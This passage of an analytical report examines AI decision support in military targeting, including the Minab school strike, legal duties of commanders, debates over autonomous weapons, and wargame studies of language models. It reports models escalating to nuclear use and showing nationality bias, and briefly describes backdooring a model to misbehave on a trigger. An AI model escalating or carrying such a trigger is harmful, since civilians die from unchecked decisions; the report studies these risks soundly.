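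They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it was unclear why they expected this. This is a narrower claim than that AI chose a school. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements could be true if staff expected a check that the product did not perform, and each side may have assumed that the other was checking the age of the records.

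| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Videos, satellite images and US officials | Very firm, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility |
| The targeting record was out of date | US officials speaking to several news organisations; dated satellite images | Firm |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Credible, but from one investigation |
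| An algorithm in Maven proposed or ranked the school | Staff entered the site into Maven, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day | Unknown, since a person may have put it there |
| Claude helped to select the school | Reports of Claude's general use in the war | No public evidence for this target |

In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. The later account deserves more weight because the inquiry was nearly finished by then. But it doesn't fully contradict the earlier one, since relying on software to do a job it wasn't doing is also a human mistake.

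The error about the school in Minab was already in the database, and nobody has reported that a detector mislabelled the building. Even a perfect detector would have helped only if someone had run it on a recent image and compared the result with the record. The 2024 figures on how often Maven misidentifies objects, which Air Force Times cites in an article that also discusses Minab, are therefore not relevant to this error.

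American forces made a similar mistake long before Maven. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. As in Minab, someone in the system had noticed a problem, but the warning did not stop the attack. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and tried to raise the matter.

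Outdated records can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. Maven may have reduced the attention people gave each record before a strike. When staff spent hours assembling a target list, they had more opportunities to open a recent image or ask a colleague about a site, though nobody can be sure they would have done so for Minab.

### What can be compared

The public evidence for both wars is better on speed than on accuracy. For Gaza, the only known error rate comes from one internal sample, reported in an account that the Israeli military rejects. For Iran, no error rate is known, and one can't be calculated from the single known mistake among 1,000 targets because investigators have not publicly examined the other 999. The UN mission also blamed the United States for a strike the same day, which killed 22 civilians at and around a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. Central Command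 denies responsibility.

Deaths are easier to count than targeting errors, but harder to trace to the software. A UN commission counted 1,462 civilians among the 2,251 Palestinians killed in the 2014 Gaza war, or about 65%. In 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call obtained figures for the later war from an Israeli intelligence database. As of May that year, the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The journalists concluded that 83% of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military disputed the numbers, and the database would omit any fighters who had not been identified by name.

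Even if both percentages were right, the rise would not show the effect of AI, because Israel also changed its aims, its limits on civilian deaths and the scale of its bombing between the two wars. A fair test would compare two campaigns with the same limits and similar targets, one planned with the software and one without it, but no such pair exists. The lack of a comparison also undermines the military's claim that its tools reduced harm. The tools may have made each strike more accurate but also made many more strikes possible.

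Whatever the software's accuracy, attacking targets faster leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Suppose 1% of the records on a list of 1,000 targets are out of date. A force that attacks all of them on the first day makes ten mistakes before anyone can learn from them. At 100 targets a day, it makes about one mistake on the first day, and if it discovers that mistake within hours, as Pentagon staff did after Minab, it can stop and recheck the other 900. The slower campaign gives the enemy time to hide or fire back, which may lead to other deaths, and neither government has published an estimate of how many.

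Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many records it had checked. It is therefore unclear whether the error behind the Minab strike was rare or one of many in the target database.

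## What the law of war asks of a commander who relies on AI

The law of war has no separate rules for targets that software proposes. A commander who acts on a recommendation must still distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, just as if a scout had reported the target. But a scout can explain what he saw and when, while software may provide only a label, a score and a location. The commander must then decide how much more checking the law requires.

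### What "everything feasible" means

The main rule on verifying targets is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the rule probably binds them too, as customary law. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

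"Feasible" usually means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats a check as feasible, and therefore compulsory, if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, danger to troops or the escape of real targets.

On this reading, less accurate software requires more checking. If 20 of every 100 nominations are wrong, a check that halves the errors prevents ten wrong nominations. If only one in 100 is wrong, the same check prevents one wrong nomination in every 200, and the law may not require it if it is burdensome. The number of targets also matters, since halving a 1% error rate on a list of 10,000 still prevents 50 mistakes. No burden on the attacker excuses attacking civilians on purpose. Wolf adds that if the error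 rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct it, using the software may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

Most legal writing about these systems concentrates on the person at the screen. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, including the choice of what the software looks for. Antennas, parked vehicles and activity at night may suggest a command post, but a hospital has them too. These signs are proxies, which often accompany a lawful target but do not make something one. Whoever chooses the proxies, or the score at which a building goes on the target list, is therefore also taking or neglecting a precaution.

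A shortage of time can make a check unfeasible, but it matters who caused the shortage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Ninety seconds of checking may be all that is feasible when the enemy is about to move, but if headquarters set that limit to meet a quota, the commander could have had longer.

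### A command post in month-old data

Suppose software uses month-old images and radio intercepts to give a three-storey building a score of 0.9 as an enemy command post. In tests with fresh data, nine out of ten buildings with this score were command posts. The commander has a missile ready and a drone half an hour away.

The 90% score describes the building as it was a month ago. If a third of command posts move within a month, the chance that this building still houses one is two-thirds of 90%, or 60%. A commander who attacked ten such buildings on their scores alone would on average hit four that were not command posts, and families may have moved into some of them.

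The protocol doesn't specify how certain an attacker must be. Rules of engagement often require "positive identification". The ICRC blog post *The Risks and Inefficacies of AI Systems in Military Targeting Support* (2024) explains this as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate. A 60% chance is hard to describe as reasonable certainty. Article 52 of the protocol also requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian building, such as a house or school, is civilian if there is doubt.

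If a drone flight would reveal three out of four mistakes, checking all ten buildings would save three of them from a wrongful attack. Whether the flight is feasible depends on the situation:

| Situation | Time available | Probable minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests that the staff are about to leave | Days | New images, and a check on who else uses the building |
| This morning's intercepts suggest that the staff will leave at noon | An hour or two | The drone flight |
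| New intercepts show the post directing shellfire at the commander's troops | Minutes | The date of the older data and the content of the new intercepts |
| Headquarters wants 100 strikes by evening | Days, as far as the enemy is concerned | The same as in the first situation |

In both urgent situations, the reason for hurrying is also fresh evidence about the building. A commander whose newest evidence is at least a month old will therefore usually struggle to show that the attack is urgent.

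According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, Israeli commanders evaluating a target must start with the underlying sensor data, image timestamps and intercepts, and then apply their professional discretion. In this case, the timestamp alone should be enough to delay the attack. If the screen shows the score without the date, the commander won't see the most important fact.

### When reliance is reasonable

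The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, even if the result was terrible. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces this idea to the Nuremberg case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. The judges held that the destruction he ordered was not criminal, given what he knew and believed at the time. Later, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to proportionality. It asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made reasonable use of the information available, would have expected.

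Relying on a tested system can meet this standard. Commanders already depend on radar and on analysts whose work they cannot repeat. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why AI must misidentify more civilians as targets than people do. If a system makes fewer such mistakes, a commander who ignores it may have to explain that decision.

But the tests must resemble the situation in which the commander will use the system, and the commander must know the results. Good results with fresh data are little evidence of how a system will perform with month-old data. Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling Danish commanders how developers trained and tested a system and what its risks are. They also argue that a commander with reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it, even if superiors have ordered its use. Commanders can't fulfil that duty if nobody tells them about the system's past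 mistakes.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the reasonable commander standard as relatively subjective, with a wide margin for judgement, and argues that the use of AI is changing the law of targeting. Trabucco and Larsen expect people to demand more certainty as the tools improve. But if most commanders come to accept the tools' scores after a few seconds, courts might start to treat that as reasonable.

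An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's software. The legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. According to the article, no published Australian doctrine sets a standard for this situation. It proposes five questions for the adviser, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. For the command post, the answer would be no until the drone arrived.

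### Whether software can judge proportionality

Suppose the drone shows officers working on the ground floor and four families living above them. The building is a military target, but the commander still has to weigh the expected harm to the families against the advantage of destroying the post.

Software can help estimate the harm an attack would cause. It can count the people seen entering a building, model the blast, and compare the expected harm from a large bomb and a small one, or from attacking now and attacking when the families are out. These estimates concern facts, and investigators can later check them against what happened.

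Many lawyers hold that software may supply estimates but must not make the judgment itself. One reason is that the law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Another is that the advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying the post may be very valuable an hour before an assault on the town, but worth little if the commander intends to go around the town. Software can take this into account only if someone enters the plan and how much the post matters to it.

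The opposing view is that commanders already use numerical rules, such as the limits on civilian deaths that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza. Software would apply a rule the same way every time, whereas two tired commanders may judge the same building differently. Some computer scientists have designed a system that would run all the legal tests, including proportionality, and argue that it could in theory comply with the law.

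Consistency is an advantage of software, but software would apply a bad rule consistently too. A limit of 20 civilian deaths shows how many someone was willing to accept, but not whether 20 would be excessive for this target today. Delegating proportionality to software therefore mostly means delegating it to whoever wrote the rule, who had never seen the buildings it would be applied to. That may be acceptable for a launcher in an empty desert, but it is much harder to defend for a command post beneath the homes of four families.

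Software that only provides estimates can still, in effect, determine a commander's decision. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* warns that such systems may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. If the software estimates 5 civilian deaths and the limit is 20, the officer may feel that nothing remains to be decided. A safer arrangement would let a high estimate put an attack on hold but never treat a low estimate as approval. A mistakenly high estimate could then delay a lawful strike and endanger troops, so the commander would need a way to override the hold.

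### Whether targeting software needs a weapons review

Article 36 of the same protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't define these terms. They clearly cover a missile, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover software that recommends where to aim it.

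Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, defines a means of warfare broadly, as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. This definition covers Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, even if people make the final decisions, but not software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC wants states to review decision-support software that influences how forces use weapons, as well as software built into weapon platforms. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) goes further and proposes reviewing all "technologies of warfare".

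US practice is narrower. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, and doesn't accept that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan cites a 1979 US Army rule that counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it has a direct injuring or damaging effect. Software that shows an analyst a list of targets would probably fall outside that rule. By contrast, Buchan would treat all of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system, because it runs without a break from detecting a rocket to intercepting it.

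Trabucco and Larsen find no international consensus. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska favours reviewing software that, among other things, is integral to military decisions and gives commanders information they can act on. Trabucco and Larsen reply that the testing done when buying a military system can address many of her concerns, and that states could add a legal check designed for software that is not a weapon.

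The choice affects what a commander learns about the software. Ordinary testing checks whether a product works, while a legal reviewer determines when its use would be unlawful and can attach conditions. Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could warn commanders about those conditions. For the command-post software, a reviewer might forbid relying on scores from data more than a week old. Under the narrow reading, nobody has to set that condition, though Article 57 still applies to each attack.

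The broad reading fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because software that sends an accurate missile to a clinic does as much harm as a missile that misses its target and hits a clinic instead. But it would also add to a duty that many states already seem to neglect. Buchan cites a 2019 article that identified fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons. Because states usually keep these reviews secret, even basic facts are in dispute. Buchan lists Israel among the countries that conduct reviews, but according to another article in JUSTICE, it doesn't.

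### Updates after approval

A company may retrain a model every few weeks, whereas a missile usually stays much the same after its legal review. The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a page in its online casebook, says that states must review a weapon again if they modify it after approval. Buchan would limit this requirement to material changes. States would not need a new review after making a drone lighter to save fuel, but they would need one after changing software that defends a network so that it can attack the enemy's network.

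Material changes are harder to identify in machine learning. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that small changes in training can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and that testing one version may take longer than producing the next. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies that want them, so that they can review products during development. This would reveal problems earlier, but advisers who helped design a product may be slow to criticise it, so someone else should make the final decision.

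Suppose retraining raises the command-post software's accuracy from 90% to 94%, but it now mislabels five clinics out of 50 instead of one. The change may not look material because the software's function is the same and its overall accuracy is higher, even though people in clinics are at greater risk. A state could test every update on a fixed set of protected buildings and order a new review if the results get worse. The test is quick to run once the set exists, but developers must not train the software on that set.

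The Cove article argues that Australia should define when an update triggers a new review, and cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 as an example of a sudden change of supplier. According to Buchan, a state buying a weapon must also decide for itself whether the weapon is lawful, and cannot rely on the seller's assurance or another state's review.

### Who is responsible for a wrong strike

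Suppose the commander doesn't send the drone, and the missile hits a clinic because the intended target, a command post, left three weeks ago. A company trained the model, a senior commander allowed nominations from data up to 60 days old, and an officer approved the strike in 30 seconds. Some critics say this leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for the deaths. Blanchard and Bruun reply that legal responsibility always stays with people and states, but they accept that opaque software and the number of people involved can make it hard to establish why an attack happened.

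The approving officer decided on the attack, so Article 57 applies directly. A software recommendation is no defence, as Trabucco and Larsen conclude about Gospel. The officer probably broke the duty to verify if the screen showed the date and the officer ignored it, but the mistake may have been reasonable if the officer had no way of seeing the date. A war crime generally requires an intentional attack on civilians or, according to some courts, a reckless one, so carelessness is usually not enough.

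The senior commander who set the 60-day limit may be responsible in two ways. On Wolf's broad reading of the duty to verify, setting the limit was part of planning the attack, so the commander had to take precautions too. Separately, command responsibility under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol applies to superiors who knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were breaking the law, and who failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A commander who knows that reviewers ignore dates and does nothing could be responsible on this second basis, but the software's errors alone are not enough, because software is not a subordinate.

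The developer is harder to hold responsible, because a company that sells a general tool doesn't usually plan or decide on particular attacks. An employee who knowingly helped with a war crime could face prosecution, and a company that hid bad test results could face claims under its contract or national law. Neither is likely to apply if the company honestly reported that it had tested the model only on fresh data and the armed forces used it on old data anyway.

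A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even without proof that a particular officer committed a crime. This answers much of the argument that AI leaves a gap in responsibility. Investigators can also consider together failures that look minor separately. In Minab, an officer might reasonably not have known about the analyst's note on the school. It is much harder to argue that the United States, which held both the note and the outdated target record, had done everything feasible.

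A narrower gap remains in criminal law, where a court may have no one to convict if several people were each a little careless but nobody was reckless or knew enough to intervene. Wars produced such cases long before AI, but software that divides a decision among more people could make them more common. State responsibility also has limits. If every precaution was reasonable, the state may not have broken the law. Even when it has, victims often have no court that can hear their claim.

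Logs of who set each threshold and what each reviewer saw would make these rules easier to apply. Khachatryan, who writes about military AI and the law, recommends making such logs tamper-resistant.

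## The arguments over letting a system attack without approval

The law of war does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack, and some officials want to drop that step for certain weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that people always choose the targets. One of them told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines the targets, but that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to a June 2026 AP report.

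One argument for removing human approval is that, in a fast fight, properly checking what the screen shows gives the enemy time to strike first, and approving it without checking protects nobody. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that a person at the "decide" step limits the whole cycle to human speed, however fast the software is. There is also a moral argument that, if software makes fewer mistakes than an exhausted soldier, requiring the soldier's approval will kill people whom the software would have spared.

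This case has four premises, which hold in different places. They also differ in whether they support keeping a supervisor or removing people altogether.

| Premise | Missile defence | Open sea | City | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some attacks come too fast for a person | Yes, if several missiles arrive together | For ships under attack | Mostly for troops under fire | Supervision |
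| Jamming cuts the link to operators | Seldom, since the crew is usually near the weapon | Often | Often | Full removal, or a weapon that gives up |
| Rivals will automate | Many forces already have | Plausible | Plausible | Neither, without the other premises |
| Machines err less than tired soldiers | Often, for speed and height | Perhaps, for large warships | No good public evidence | Depends on test results |

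### Testing the premises

Speed matters most in missile defence, where a ship's crew may have only a minute and a half to respond. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the approvals take two minutes. If the officer instead supervises and steps in only to stop the weapon, it can fire without delay while the officer watches the radar for an airliner. Removing the supervisor would be faster only if supervisors often stopped the weapon by mistake.

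In a city, the attacker usually sets the pace. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Officials say people made the decisions in that campaign. Their approvals, whatever their quality, did not prevent it from moving very fast.

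The Cipher Brief makes its case first for cyber operations, where it thinks lives are less directly at stake. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. These figures are a good reason to let software isolate a computer or install a patch without approval, but a much weaker reason to let it attack somebody else's network, which may belong to a hospital that the real attacker has broken into.

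Jamming is the only premise that supports removing human control entirely, because a jammed link can't carry an order to fire or an order to stop. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator. But a drone could instead continue toward a target the operator has already chosen. If the operator selects a rocket launcher and loses the link when the drone is one kilometre away, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the software only has to track the launcher for another 36 seconds. Under the US directive this is a semi-autonomous attack, since a person chose the target.

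The harder case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has selected a target. It can return, crash somewhere harmless or search for a target alone. If it is allowed to search whenever the link fails, an enemy can end human supervision by jamming the link, and could put decoys beside a village before doing so. It is easier to justify letting a weapon search for large warships for two hours in an area of open sea without merchant shipping, because a destroyer is hard to disguise as a fishing boat and there are few civilians to mistake for a target.

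The premise about rivals is often the most influential in politics, but there is little public evidence for it. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people in these decisions. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. The article cites no document or test to support this, and Chinese experts have published their own worries about whether commanders could trust such systems.

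Even if Coffman is right, a rival's decision to automate is a reason to copy it only where automation wins fights. A weapon that fires at anything that moves will waste ammunition on animals. If both sides automate, their relative speed may also stay the same while both have less time to correct a mistake. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch responds to the argument that "if we don't build it, they will" by saying that the United States is ignoring its ability to shape international norms. She points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which other states concluded without some of the major military powers. Those treaties show that an agreement is possible without every state, but such an agreement doesn't help a navy whose enemy hasn't joined it.

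Ramos (2026) opposes removing human approval, but his *We Shot the Wrong People* gives an example of a tired soldier's mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

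Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision, because soldiers in close combat have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

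His case also shows that a soldier can usually have the machine's advice, so comparing a tired soldier alone with a machine alone is incomplete. Removing approval reduces mistakes only if the person rejects good advice more often than they catch bad advice. That can happen, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* overlooked correct altitude data. In the 2024 comparison, though, soldiers recognised tanks more reliably than Maven did. Today's detectors may well have improved, but no armed force has published results showing that they do better than a person who uses them.

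### The case against

Opponents of removing human approval include Human Rights Watch, some veterans such as Ramos, and Anthropic, which sought a contractual assurance that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that targeting could move faster than human checks even where people remain involved.

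One argument against allowing this is that software fails unpredictably outside the conditions in which developers tested it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that developers train by rewarding decisions that follow existing doctrine. It may do badly against an enemy that uses irregular tactics, which are by definition hard to include in the training data. They also describe how an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. More testing might not find the trigger, because the testers don't know what to look for.

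People also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Ramos did, but a person may notice that something is odd and wait. Software waits only if its designers have given it a way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Strict limits on area, duration and target type address much of this objection on the open sea, but less of it in a city, where the enemy can change clothes, vehicles and habits within the permitted area.

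Another argument is that drones running the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose 200 soldiers each have a 1% chance of mistaking a certain type of irrigation truck for a launcher, and each meets one such truck. On average they attack two trucks. Now suppose 200 drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it makes this mistake every time and a 99% chance that it never does. The drones also attack two trucks on average, but in practice they attack either all 200 or none. The average error rate is the same for the soldiers and the drones, so it doesn't reflect the risk of 200 mistaken attacks.

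Defenders of automation can reply that a shared mistake is also easier to fix. One update corrects every drone, while 200 soldiers would each need retraining and some would forget it. This is an advantage if somebody discovers the mistake early. Commanders could cap the number of attacks before a person inspects the results, so that the drones wrongly attack ten trucks at worst instead of 200. However, a drone that has lost its link can't report back, so the cap would have to apply to how many drones a unit launches.

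The moral objection is that somebody should consider a human being before killing them, and that a weapon cannot do this by matching a sensor reading to a description. This objection would remain even if the software were more accurate than people. Ramos writes that computers process arrays of pixels and do not see a child, a rifle or a broom. When his own order went wrong, he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

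The usual reply is that war already kills people whom nobody has considered. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. Dean Korsak, a retired US Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose that a landmine, once laid, can't distinguish friend from foe and is difficult to control or recall. Both sides can use the comparison, since many states banned anti-personnel mines partly for that reason. Supporters of removing human approval can also ask whether a family would rather lose someone to a careful machine or to a careless person. Most families would presumably want whichever was less likely to kill their relative.

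The objection is strongest against a weapon that searches for people and has almost no force against one that shoots down missiles with nobody aboard. It also applies to an officer who approves a strike in four seconds without looking at the footage, because that officer hasn't considered the people targeted either. Meeting the objection therefore takes more than requiring an officer to press an approval button.

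Opponents also fear that automation will turn small clashes into large ones. If the ships of two navies automatically fire back at whatever appears to attack them, one false detection can start a battle that neither government ordered. Fast defences that only intercept missiles can prevent a war, since a country that shoots down a missile has less to avenge than one that loses 200 sailors. That argument doesn't cover weapons that also attack the ship that seems to have launched the missile.

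### Language models in wargames

Software can also affect escalation by advising leaders. Researchers study this by having language models play wargames, simulated conflicts in which each player chooses moves for a country or a commander.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made the subject well known but is now mainly of historical interest. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an untuned version of GPT-4, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. In the scenario that began without any attack, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26.

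GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear attack in roughly 0.2% of their actions, and the untuned model did so in about 7%. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use nuclear weapons in any of their 30 runs, although Tangermann writes in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes* that all five models were willing to recommend them.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides announced what they intended to do, and were free to lie, before moving at the same time. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the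 eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne points out that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation. After each turn, territory went to whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The steps for resolving a turn counted territory and military forces but not civilian deaths. A model playing to win that could see the results of earlier turns therefore had good reason to escalate. The game also had an accident rule, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the accident rule substituted it for a less extreme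 action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

The accident rule took effect at least once in 86% of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misreports this figure as the share of games in which the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected a different game to produce similar results, but it didn't. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using those weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more than any general tendency of the model to escalate. But each version had only a few runs, and players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu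 as Payne's did, so League and Dawson can't say which difference mattered.

The largest test so far found much lower rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models with questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers.

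GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include at least one use. The difference between that and the 95% in Payne's games probably reflects the rules, the deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

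Details that should not matter, or should matter less, can also change the advice:

- Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.
- In the same study, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.
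- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models an identical crisis in different languages. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.
- *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after text that primed them to think about coercion.

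An informal test of a still newer model found that the enemy's nationality affected whether it chose to strike. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy was Chinese and in none of 32 when it was American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a buyer who had tested only Opus would have missed it. One blogger's test is modest evidence, but the gap is too large to be chance.

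### Comparisons with people

Testing whether a model escalates more than people would requires human players in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon handle targeting.

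Lamparth and colleagues write that the simulated teams discussed their options in "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff that used such a model to play the enemy might therefore learn little about how a particular leader would behave.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with business students in four simulated crises, none of them nuclear. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Players had three to six options for each decision, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students little more often than chance. This doesn't mean the models chose worse than the students, and students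 are a poor guide to what a president would do.

These experiments can show that a model's advice changes with the goal, the deadline or the language, or when the question is repeated, which matters to anyone choosing an adviser. They can't show how often a real leader would follow the advice, or how a model would behave inside a military system with its own instructions and secret data. League and Dawson also note that wargames push human players towards action in a way that real crises don't. A more useful experiment would give officials the same crisis, let a random half of them consult a model, and compare the two groups' decisions.

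### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case for removing approval, because one mistake could irreversibly kill millions of people. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment with no means of verification. A US defence law passed the following month states a national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Under this principle, a person must act before a weapon launches, and silence or a lost connection is not enough. The law does not prohibit AI elsewhere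 in nuclear command.

AI could also be used in early warning, where it would examine satellite and radar data and report that an attack seems to be under way. In launch decisions, AI would turn such a report into an order to fire. A state can use AI for early warning without using it for launch decisions, and the 2024 commitments mainly concern launch decisions.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why the separation matters. On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites when the computer reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov had no launch authority. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed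 nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

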